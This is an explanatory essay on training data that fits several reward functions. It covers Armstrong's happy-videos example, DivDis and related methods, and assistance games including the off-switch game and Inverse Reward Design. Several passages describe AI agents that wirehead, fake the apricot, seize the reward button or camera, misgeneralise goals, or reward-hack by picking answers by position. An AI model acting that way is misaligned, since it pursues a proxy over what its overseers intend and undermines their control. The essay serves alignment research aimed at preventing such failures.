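# Training data that fits more than one reward function: candidate rewards, human feedback and conservative mixtures

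## Why the same videos fit two different rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software, called an agent, learns from scores instead of step-by-step instructions. The designers supply a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or to a whole history of situations, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the number large. A reward function for chess can give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody can write such a simple rule for human happiness, so designers often give the agent examples and let it work out a reward function from them.

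A set of examples can fit more than one reward function. An agent that learns the wrong one may behave well while its circumstances resemble the examples, and badly when they no longer do. In 2022, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at the company Aligned AI, gave the example of an AI trained on videos of happy humans, which could learn either "make humans happy" or "make videos of happy humans".

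### Rewards, policies and a change of setting

A reward function ranks outcomes. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, and it determines which outcomes come about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect the two in the usual way. In a given environment each policy π leads to each outcome o with some probability ρ(o | π), and the agent picks the policy with the largest expected reward:

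Σₒ ρ(o | π) · r(o)

If two reward functions give the same number to every outcome that can occur during training, then every policy has the same sum under both, and an agent that pursues one scores equally well on the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but may produce different behaviour outside it.

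An agent eventually meets situations that differ systematically from its training data, the examples it learned from. Machine-learning researchers call this distributional shift. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates the effect with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart always meant the permanent loss of the person. The old examples were correct, but medicine has since created cases in which the heart stops and the person survives. A police AI that had learned the old definition would today arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for safely extending a concept or a goal to such new cases.

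The agent can also cause the change itself. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see the apricot. While the agent is weak, it can get the button pressed only by putting an apricot on the plate, so "put an apricot on the plate" and "get the button pressed" lead to the same actions. A more capable agent could instead make a fake apricot or take control of the button, even if nothing else in the room had changed.

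### Four situations

Armstrong calls the collection of videos D0. The intended reward, R1, is "make humans happy", and the video reward, R2, is "make videos of happy humans". A superintelligent AI that pursued R2 might fill the universe with such videos, which people who worry about AI regard as a standard failure. Armstrong also makes the less familiar point that R1 fits D0 too.

Four situations are enough to show why the same videos fit two different rewards. For simplicity, each reward is 1 when its target is present and 0 otherwise.

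| Situation | R1: happy humans | R2: videos of happy humans | Present in D0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy human on camera | 1 | 1 | Yes, in every video |
| A happy human with no camera nearby | 1 | 0 | No |
| A fabricated video with no human behind it | 0 | 1 | No |
| Neither a happy human nor a video of one | 0 | 0 | Only if the designers add counter-examples |

R1 and R2 assign the same reward when a happy human is on camera and when there is neither a human nor a video. They assign different rewards when a happy human is not filmed and when the video is fabricated, but D0 contains neither case. Adding a million more real videos of happy people would not help distinguish R1 from R2, because both assign the same reward to those videos.

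Obvious counter-examples don't help distinguish the two rewards either. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong allows for videos of sad people with a lower reward. But a video of a sad person neither shows a happy human nor is a video of one, so R1 and R2 both give it 0.

The two gaps in D0 have different causes. Designers could add a fabricated video and label it 0 if they thought to do so, but they could not add a happy human who was never filmed, because D0 contains only videos.

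With a verdict of 0 or 1 for each of four situations, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Labels for the filmed human and the empty case fix two of the verdicts, so 2² = 4 rules still fit the labels: R1, R2, a rule that rewards either a happy human or a video, and a rule that requires both. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations and squares the number of possible rules.

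### Where the example comes from

The example goes back to a dispute about smiling faces. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, and that Yudkowsky knew this.

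Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* took up that reply. He imagined training data in which smiles are labelled positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars negative. The machine later encounters a molecular smiley face. One classification counts it as a smile and another doesn't, but both agree with every label in the training data. The data doesn't show which one the machine will adopt, because that depends on how it generalises, or which one is correct, because that depends on what people want.

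Hibbard was right that a network can learn the distinction if somebody supplies smiley faces labelled "not a smile", but his reply does not cover objects that nobody thought to include in the training data. Armstrong's version is harder to answer in this way. Better face recognition can separate smiley faces from people because they look different, but it would not help with videos, since a good enough fabricated video could match a real recording pixel for pixel.

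### Two families of rewards

Armstrong expects a great many reward functions to fit D0 in practice, but he thinks the simplest fall into two rough families, those that depend on the video feed and those that depend on the humans the camera recorded. The families correspond to two ends of a causal chain. A person's mood shows in their face, light from the face reaches a camera, and the camera writes a file. Rewards in the video family depend on the file, its pixels or the number of such files, while those in the human family depend on the person, perhaps on a mood, a reaction or a hormone level.

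The video family fits the data at least as well as the human family, and often slightly better, because whoever labels the videos sees only what is on the screen. If an actor fakes a smile, the label "happy" matches the picture but not the actor's feelings, so R2 fits the label and R1 does not. The reverse cannot happen as long as the labeller has only the video to go on, since facts about the person can affect the label only through the picture.

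Armstrong concedes the point. In his interview with AXRP, he described the video reading as wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal meant to measure its success, and said that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data "because it fits perfectly". He then argued that real humans explain the data almost as well. In his view, an AI with a good model of the world already has some notion of people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and would find it much easier to fit the videos to those people than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it. The proposal depends on it, because an agent that never comes up with R1 cannot ask about it or give it any weight.

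Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are much less hopeful in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never separate the message from the thing the message is about. Their article for lay readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, uses the example of a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera, and its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image. To find out which of the two matters, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

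The parallel with the happy videos is close but not complete. The agent with the box keeps receiving rewards through the camera, so its experiment produces a result, which supports the camera hypothesis. An agent that has only D0 receives no reward for a fabricated video. Its data does not refute R2, but it also does not confirm R2 over R1 in the cases where the two differ, so the parallel does not rule out Armstrong's approach.

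Even a reward from the right family may be the wrong one. Armstrong warns that "happy" is a gross simplification of what anybody would need to define, and his R1 covers two aims, to make more happy humans and to make more humans happy. A higher birth rate might serve the first and do nothing for the second. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could know perfectly which human expressions count as smiles and still wire people's faces into permanent ones. Its reward would concern real humans rather than videos, but would still be far from what the designers meant.

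### Proxy rewards, goal misgeneralisation and Goodhart's law

A proxy reward is a reward that tracks the intended one in training but may differ from it elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for the number of unit tests its code passes, when its owner wants software that works. R2 is a proxy for R1.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts this with incompetence. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent still avoided obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent's behaviour need only be consistent with the wrong goal and inconsistent with the intended one. The agent does not have to "desire" the wrong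 goal or represent it internally.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. "Choose the correct answer" and "choose A" therefore earned the same reward, and the models came to choose by position. Further training on questions without this bias reversed the shift, though unevenly. Unlike D0, those questions include cases in which the two rewards differ.

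Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Franklin and colleagues explain that whoever selects hard for a proxy selects for the goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that in current systems, strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the designers used to build the proxy, where the proxy stops tracking the goal. A modest effort to produce more videos of happy people might well involve cheering some people up, but an all-out effort would copy existing videos instead, because copying a file takes almost no work.

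These ideas overlap. In *Value generalisation value correction*, a later post about an agent that learns the wrong reward in a simple game, Armstrong lists goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended reward) and Goodhart failures as possible names for what went wrong. He says most of them are "tightly related".

### Three moves

Armstrong would like the agent to deduce R1 from D0, but he does not require it. He first wants the agent to generate R1 as a candidate alongside R2, which he would already count as a good success. Most training methods instead produce a single policy that fits one of the possible rewards, without anyone having compared that reward with the others.

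Once the agent has both candidates, it can ask its designers which one they meant. Armstrong's work has focused on generating the candidates, partly because they must exist before anyone can choose among them, and partly because a question about them may have no clear answer. His example is "liberty", which people could extend to new circumstances in several defensible ways.

The agent can also act without an answer by maximising a conservative mixture of the two rewards, such as log(R1) + log(R2), where R1 and R2 are amounts, for example of happy humans and of videos. Each additional unit of either adds less than the one before, and the sum falls sharply if either approaches zero. Armstrong expects an agent with this objective to make many videos of happy humans and also to make many humans happy.

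## The case for generating several candidate rewards

Armstrong splits extending a reward to new situations into two stages. The agent first generates several ways the reward could extend, and then a person or a rule has to choose among them. The first stage succeeds once R1 is among the candidates, and Armstrong considers most of the problem solved at that point.

Ordinary training produces a single candidate reward, so the agent has no way to notice that its data were ambiguous. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong said that ensembles, which train several models on the same data, produce a few more candidates. Bayesian methods produce a huge number by spreading probability over a whole space of hypotheses, but somebody has to choose the starting probabilities beforehand, which he called "a bit of a cheat".

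In Armstrong's commercial example, a retail chain uses old recordings to train its cameras to spot shoplifters, but shoplifting in those recordings may correlate with race or style of dress. A single classifier trained on them could end up detecting any of the three. Armstrong would have the system produce separate classifiers for "shoplifters", "racial groups" and "clothes style", and then ask which one it should use.

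### How far behind R2 does R1 come?

Armstrong conjectures, without proof, that R1 fits the labels almost as well as R2 does, and far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. A made-up example illustrates this. Suppose that half of 100 videos are labelled happy and half sad, and that in two of them an actor faked the mood. The fit of a hypothesis can be measured by how many bits are needed to record the labels given that hypothesis, with fewer bits meaning a better fit. R2 needs none, because the labels follow from what is on the screen. R1 needs about 14 bits to account for the two faked moods. A quantity unrelated to the videos matches the labels only half the time, so it needs all 100 bits.

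The gap between R1 and R2 is less comfortable. Fourteen bits make R1 more than ten thousand times less probable than R2, if the two started level. With 1,000 videos and the same share of fakes, the gap grows to about 141 bits. An agent that weighted its candidates by probability would then all but ignore R1, even though R1 still ranked far above the moons of Jupiter. So the conjecture helps most if the agent keeps a list of distinct candidates and does not let the best-fitting one crowd out the others. (The sum also leaves aside how many rival hypotheses there are, which is a separate objection.)

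Armstrong wanted theoretical and experimental results on the conjecture because the answer affects how hard the alignment problem is. If the conjecture holds, he thinks it would help solve symbol grounding, the problem of how a system's internal symbols come to refer to things in the world. Designers could then define human happiness by pointing at happy humans instead of writing a very long definition. If it holds only weakly, they would need more training data, though he does not expect anyone ever to have perfect data.

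The ranking would also be useful alongside a formula that identifies wireheading without reference to human values. Armstrong hopes for such a formula, and gave about 40% odds that a good enough one exists. It might exploit a difference in scale, because an agent that captures its own measuring device changes a small part of the universe, while the reward it was supposed to pursue concerns a much larger part. With such a formula, designers could remove R2 from the list, and the strongest remaining candidate would be close to what they wanted.

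### Which features come apart

A list of candidates is useful only if it is short, but any dataset fits an enormous number of rules. Armstrong illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. One class of pictures shows a 0 above another 0, and the other shows a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer can find hundreds, because any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of the top 0, is enough to classify the picture.

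Unlabelled data, which are observations of new situations without reward information, narrow this down. If the agent then sees many pictures of a 0 above a 1 and of a 1 above a 0, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. The left and right halves of the top digit still change together, so a rule based on the left half always gives the same answer as a rule based on the right half, and the agent can treat them as one. If it instead sees pictures in which only half of the top digit has changed, it has to treat them as separate rules. Armstrong said that this point was obvious in hindsight, but that he realised it only through practical work with image classifiers.

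It fits his broader account of how concepts fail. Franklin and colleagues argue that, outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of correlated features. They call it "model splintering" when those features stop occurring together and the old label no longer applies as well. An agent can learn from unlabelled data which features no longer occur together, but not which of them people care about.

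In the happy-video example, the agent's ordinary experience of the world would have to serve the same purpose. The agent could see happy people who aren't being filmed, and computer-animated videos made without a happy person. Neither observation comes with a reward, but together they give the agent grounds for treating R1 and R2 as separate hypotheses.

### How Diversify and Disambiguate works

Armstrong took the names of his two stages from DivDis, a method for image and text classification. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces the method with the example of labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label all of these pictures correctly by using either the animal or the background. Ordinary training tends to settle on whichever feature is easier to learn, and nobody finds out which one it was until the classifier is given a picture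 that separates them, such as a cow on sand.

DivDis uses one neural network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share nearly all of the network, and each gives its own answer for every picture. Training uses two sets of data: the labelled source data, in which animal and background always go together, and an unlabelled target set, in which they do not. It minimises a sum of three terms:

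Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is head number i, and the designers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂. L_xent is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels. L_MI is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled pictures:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) ⊗ p(ŷⱼ) )

The penalty measures how far the joint distribution of the two heads' predictions is from what it would be if the predictions were independent. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four possible pairs of predictions occurs a quarter of the time. Independent predictions would give the same frequencies (½ × ½), so the penalty is zero. If both heads classify by animal,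 they always agree, and the penalty is one bit.

Lee and colleagues point out that if the heads were simply rewarded for disagreeing, one head could give the opposite of another's answers on the unlabelled pictures while relying on the same feature. Penalising mutual information rules this out, because two heads that always disagree also receive a penalty of one bit.

A head can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture, which makes it independent of all the others but useless. L_reg prevents this by penalising a head whose overall mix of answers differs from an expected mix, such as the one in the labelled data. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the heads first learned much the same function, then diverged later in training while still fitting the labels.

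To choose between the heads, the designers need information from outside the two datasets. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, has a person label the few at the top, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The designers can also label randomly chosen pictures, but this takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the pictures. Or they can look at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on, which requires no new labels.

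Lee and colleagues also bound the cost of choosing with random labels. With N heads, a gap Δ between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up, and a permitted chance δ of picking wrongly, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels. With two heads, a gap of 30 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, m is about 98. A hundred heads would need about 185, so a long list costs little. A small gap costs a great deal: at 10 points the two heads already need about 877 labels. R1 and R2 would give the same verdict in many everyday situations, which makes random labels a poor way to separate them and puts the burden on finding situations where they differ.

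### What the 2022 experiments found

The main tests removed every training example for which the shortcut would predict the wrong label. The Waterbirds dataset, for instance, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto landscapes. Lee and colleagues trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and used a mixed set as the unlabelled data. They marked such versions "CC", for complete correlation. The table gives accuracy on the group classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. Group DRO is an earlier method that focuses training on whichever group the model classifies worst.

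| Benchmark | Intended feature | Shortcut | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
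| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis performed best in every test except the one on wavy hair, where even standard training beat it. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because the other methods had neither the unlabelled pictures nor the extra labels (16 in most of these tests). In a fairer test where the other methods also had labels, DivDis with 4 labels still outperformed two other methods that used 128.

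Another comparison is directly relevant to Armstrong's decision to work on the candidates first. When Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks separately and then used labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 36.0%, because both networks had learned to rely on the background. The independence penalty accounts for most of the improvement from 36.0% to 82.4%.

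In another task, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training. Existing methods identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One label was enough to find the right head if the method chose the most informative picture to label, and about 32 were enough if the pictures were chosen at random.

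Results on medical images were more modest. Classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can learn to detect the chest drain that doctors use to treat it, which makes them less reliable for untreated patients. Armstrong uses this as an example of two candidates that a system ought to separate. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUC, a standard performance measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737. The selected head still did much better for patients with a drain, with an AUC of 0.902. Lee and colleagues had also balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about drains beforehand. On a large collection of tumour images from a new hospital, where nobody had identified a shortcut, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best competing method.

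### What later work changed

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested the published code for DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, under varied conditions. They assumed a perfect chooser and scored each method by its best head, because a chooser cannot select a hypothesis that is missing. Even with this assumption, performance was fragile when the conditions changed.

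The performance of both methods depended on how often the shortcut and the intended feature agreed in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, while D-BAT, which pushes heads to disagree on every unlabelled example, did best when they never agreed. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points away from its best point. DivDis's penalty pushes heads to be independent, and for two balanced features, independence means agreeing on exactly half the examples. DivDis therefore in effect assumes how often the features disagree, but there is no guarantee that data from the real world will contain happy humans and videos of them in those proportions.

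The choice of network also mattered. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. With its second-best network, DivDis scored about 49% on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 82.4% in the original paper. Benoit and colleagues also changed the unlabelled data used by D-BAT while keeping the training data fixed. A simple network scored 89.2% and a more elaborate one 56.7% with one unlabelled set, but 55.4% and 77.0% respectively with another.

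Increasing the number of heads from two to five barely changed the results on Waterbirds-CC, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads. In the 2022 paper, four heads had some benefit over two, but on pictures assembled from four images, which contained four features to find.

Variety alone is not enough. With two classes, 20 unlabelled pictures allow 2²⁰ labellings, more than a million, and a flexible network can produce any of them while still fitting the training data. Benoit and colleagues give a short proof that for n such pictures there are sets of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which every pair disagrees on at least half of the pictures and none beats random guessing. The proof does not establish that training would find such a set, but it does show that any success the methods have comes partly from the network's tendency to learn some rules rather than others. Armstrong conjectures a tendency of this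 kind, that an agent with a good world model favours rules about people. If he is wrong, making the candidates differ more will not add R1 to the list.

Later research extended the scheme from classifiers to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to human preferences. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called HyRe, which trains up to a hundred heads with little extra computation and then uses one to five labelled examples from a particular user to weight them. The weight of head k is proportional to exp(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is its total error on those examples. If one of two heads makes no mistakes on five examples and the other makes three, the better head gets about 95% of the weight. HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks.

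HyRe drops the independence penalty. Its heads differ because each has a fixed random component, which was enough for the preference tasks. The training data for those tasks came from many people who disagreed, so the labels already reflected different interpretations. D0 has no such disagreement, so heads that vary only at random might all converge on the video.

Reweighting is also limited by the heads it has. In one experiment, the average of all heads scored 50.9% at judging which answers were harmless. Reweighting raised this to 57.7%, but a model retrained for the task reached 73.3%. Reweighting helped little with harder changes of setting, where probably no combination of the heads could express the right answer. Armstrong's company has since pursued the same goal with a method called ACE and a benchmark of happy and sad faces.

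### Easier to learn policies, easier to mix rewards

Unlike these systems, which give answers, Armstrong's agent has to act. Armstrong plans to generate the candidate rewards, combine them conservatively, and then find the policy that maximises the combination. But he is unsure which kind of algorithm will turn out best, because policies seem easier to learn but harder to mix than rewards.

Policies are easier to learn than reward functions because training acts on them directly, making actions that score well more likely. A policy needs to work only in the situations that come up, while a reward function also has to assign values to situations the agent has never met, and the training data don't determine those values. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a policy that suited the reward "reach the right-hand end", but it had not produced that reward in a form a designer could inspect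 or combine with another.

Candidate rewards can be combined more usefully than candidate policies. Suppose a CoinRun agent starts halfway between a coin on its left and the end of the level on its right, and the level stops when the agent reaches the end. One policy always heads for the coin and the other always heads right. An agent that picks between them at random on every step wanders about, and half the time it reaches the end without the coin. An agent that picks one policy at the start also misses the coin half the time. If the rewards are added instead, with one point for the coin and one for the end, the best plan is to fetch the coin and then go right, which neither policy does. Somebody still has to decide how many points each is worth, but a planner can then find the best behavior for the combined reward.

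An agent built this way needs a planner that accepts an objective it was not trained on, and many trained agents lack one. The agent also has to keep its candidate rewards separate until it combines them. In the HyRe experiments, a plain average of the heads often did worse than one well-chosen head, because averaging mixes interpretations that are each sensible on their own.

The agent's candidate rewards must also apply to its model of the world, not just to its camera feed. In the bird and camel pictures, both features are visible in the image, so a head can learn either one. But a happy person and a perfect fake of one can produce identical pixels. A head that receives only pixels must give both the same score, so it cannot represent R1. Adding more heads or strengthening the penalty that pushes them apart would not change this.

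## The case for staying uncertain and asking the human

An agent with both R1 and R2 on its list could pursue the one that fits the videos better, or it could give each a probability and look for evidence that would change those probabilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for the second approach since 2016 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues. They think the agent should treat whatever its designers supply, even a finished reward function, as evidence about what people want.

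*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this idea as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Both players do better if the robot learns what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to program those behaviors.

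Such games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier attempts used small grid worlds and around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. The choice between R1 and R2 could belong to this class if one clear answer settled it.

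### Why uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer

Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to an agent that cannot learn more about it. If the agent gives R1 and R2 a probability of one half each and learns nothing more, maximising expected reward means maximising ½R1 + ½R2, which is just another fixed reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this no longer holds once a person can give the agent more information.

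In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8 on average because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm, so Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

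The argument depends on the human's judgement. A robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait for somebody who makes mistakes, and a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with a fallible human, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

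Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot deferred to the human more but produced less value when it was more uncertain than its evidence warranted. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same view to reward functions that designers write by hand. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so the value her reward function gives it is arbitrary.

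The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. It assumes nothing about how those functions perform elsewhere. A reward is a weighted sum of the features of the robot's path, such as the number of steps on grass. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, w* for the weights she really wants and M̃ for the training environment, the assumption is

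P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average features of the paths the robot takes in training when it follows w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability of w* before the robot sees Alice's reward function. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. Without Z(w*), a reward that gave high scores to every path would look more likely than it should.

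No path in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava always multiplies zero, both in the exponential and in Z. Alice's reward function therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and its probabilities for the lava weight don't change from their starting values. The robot learns a good deal about grass, because different weights on grass would have led to different paths.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of possible weights wᵢ from the distribution and looks for the path ξ whose worst score is highest:

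ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

A path through lava scores badly under at least some of the sampled weights, so the robot goes around it. In preliminary tests, a stricter version that took the worst case separately at each step was more reliable. With that version, no single sampled reward had to capture the danger of every kind of terrain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested Inverse Reward Design in small grid worlds, counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava directly, but nothing in training had shown whether lava was good or bad. A robot that took the given reward literally might drive through the lava, while the one using Inverse Reward Design avoided it.

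Another version resembles the happy-video problem more closely. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every type of terrain in training, so rewards based on either sensor fit the training environment equally well, just as R1 and R2 both fit D0. In the test, some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

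The hardest version had no lava detector. Each type of terrain produced 50 raw measurements, and the designers fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava almost as well as in the simple versions. It did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead of the raw measurements. The robot has to find weights that match the behaviour Alice's reward produced in training and work out how uncertain those weights are. Finding the weights is much easier when her reward is a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

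A drawback of the worst-case planner is that it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. They also warned that the method works poorly unless the initial probabilities give some weight to the true reward or a good approximation of it.

### Choosing what to ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions to the human. In its example, Alice is training an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the best flight on offer, a non-stop one for $7, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. Inverse Reward Design can infer only that the $7 flight is the best, which gives no information about her preference on overnight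 flights.

In the active method, the agent asks Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. In one question, the first reward function leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but her choice of the second shows that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight. The agent then updates its probabilities with the 2017 formula.

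To decide what to ask, the agent calculates the expected information gain of each possible question:

I = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the agent is about what Alice will answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew the true reward. Subtracting the second term stops the agent from choosing questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing.

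In the happy-video example, suppose the agent gives R1 and R2 equal probability and asks whether a happy human nobody is filming should receive a reward. R1 predicts "yes" and R2 predicts "no". The table gives the results for this question and three variations.

| Question | H(answer) | H(answer), true reward known | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilmed happy human, answered without error | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
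| Unfilmed happy human, 10% error rate | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Unfilmed happy human, answered by tossing a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Happy human on camera, answered without error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error-free answer settles the matter. With a 10% error rate, an answer of "yes" moves R1 from 50% to 90%, and a second, independent "yes" moves it to 98.8%. If the two answers conflict, the agent is back at 50%. The question about the filmed human yields nothing, because both rewards predict "yes". (All of this assumes that the person answering can see the difference and that the agent does not influence the answer.)

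If the agent gives equal probability to all four rules that fit the labels, it needs two error-free answers to tell them apart, one about the unfilmed human and one about a fabricated video. In CoinRun, one yes-or-no answer would distinguish "get the coin" from "reach the end of the level".

This result depends heavily on the equal starting probabilities. In the earlier calculation with 100 labelled videos, two faked moods put R1 about 14 bits behind R2. An agent starting from there would expect the same question to provide less than a thousandth of a bit of information, because it would be almost certain that the answer was "no". If it asked anyway and the answers had a 10% error rate, R1 would need five answers in a row in its favour to become the more likely candidate. An agent that chooses questions by expected information may therefore never ask the question that would correct it.

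### How well the active methods work

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on choosing between 100 flights with 20 features each, and on moving around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent usually started with a million possible true rewards, asked a simulated human questions to narrow them down, and then planned in 100 new environments. In one comparison, asking small, randomly chosen questions led to better results than ordinary Inverse Reward Design after as few as five questions. Choosing informative questions helped further, especially later on, when a random question was unlikely to address what the agent still didn't know.

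In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features. Agents that allowed for such combinations could learn the reward even from questions about simpler rewards. Agents that wrongly assumed a simple weighted sum became confident but performed badly in new environments. Low uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the right reward, since the agent may have only narrowed down a set of candidates that did not include it.

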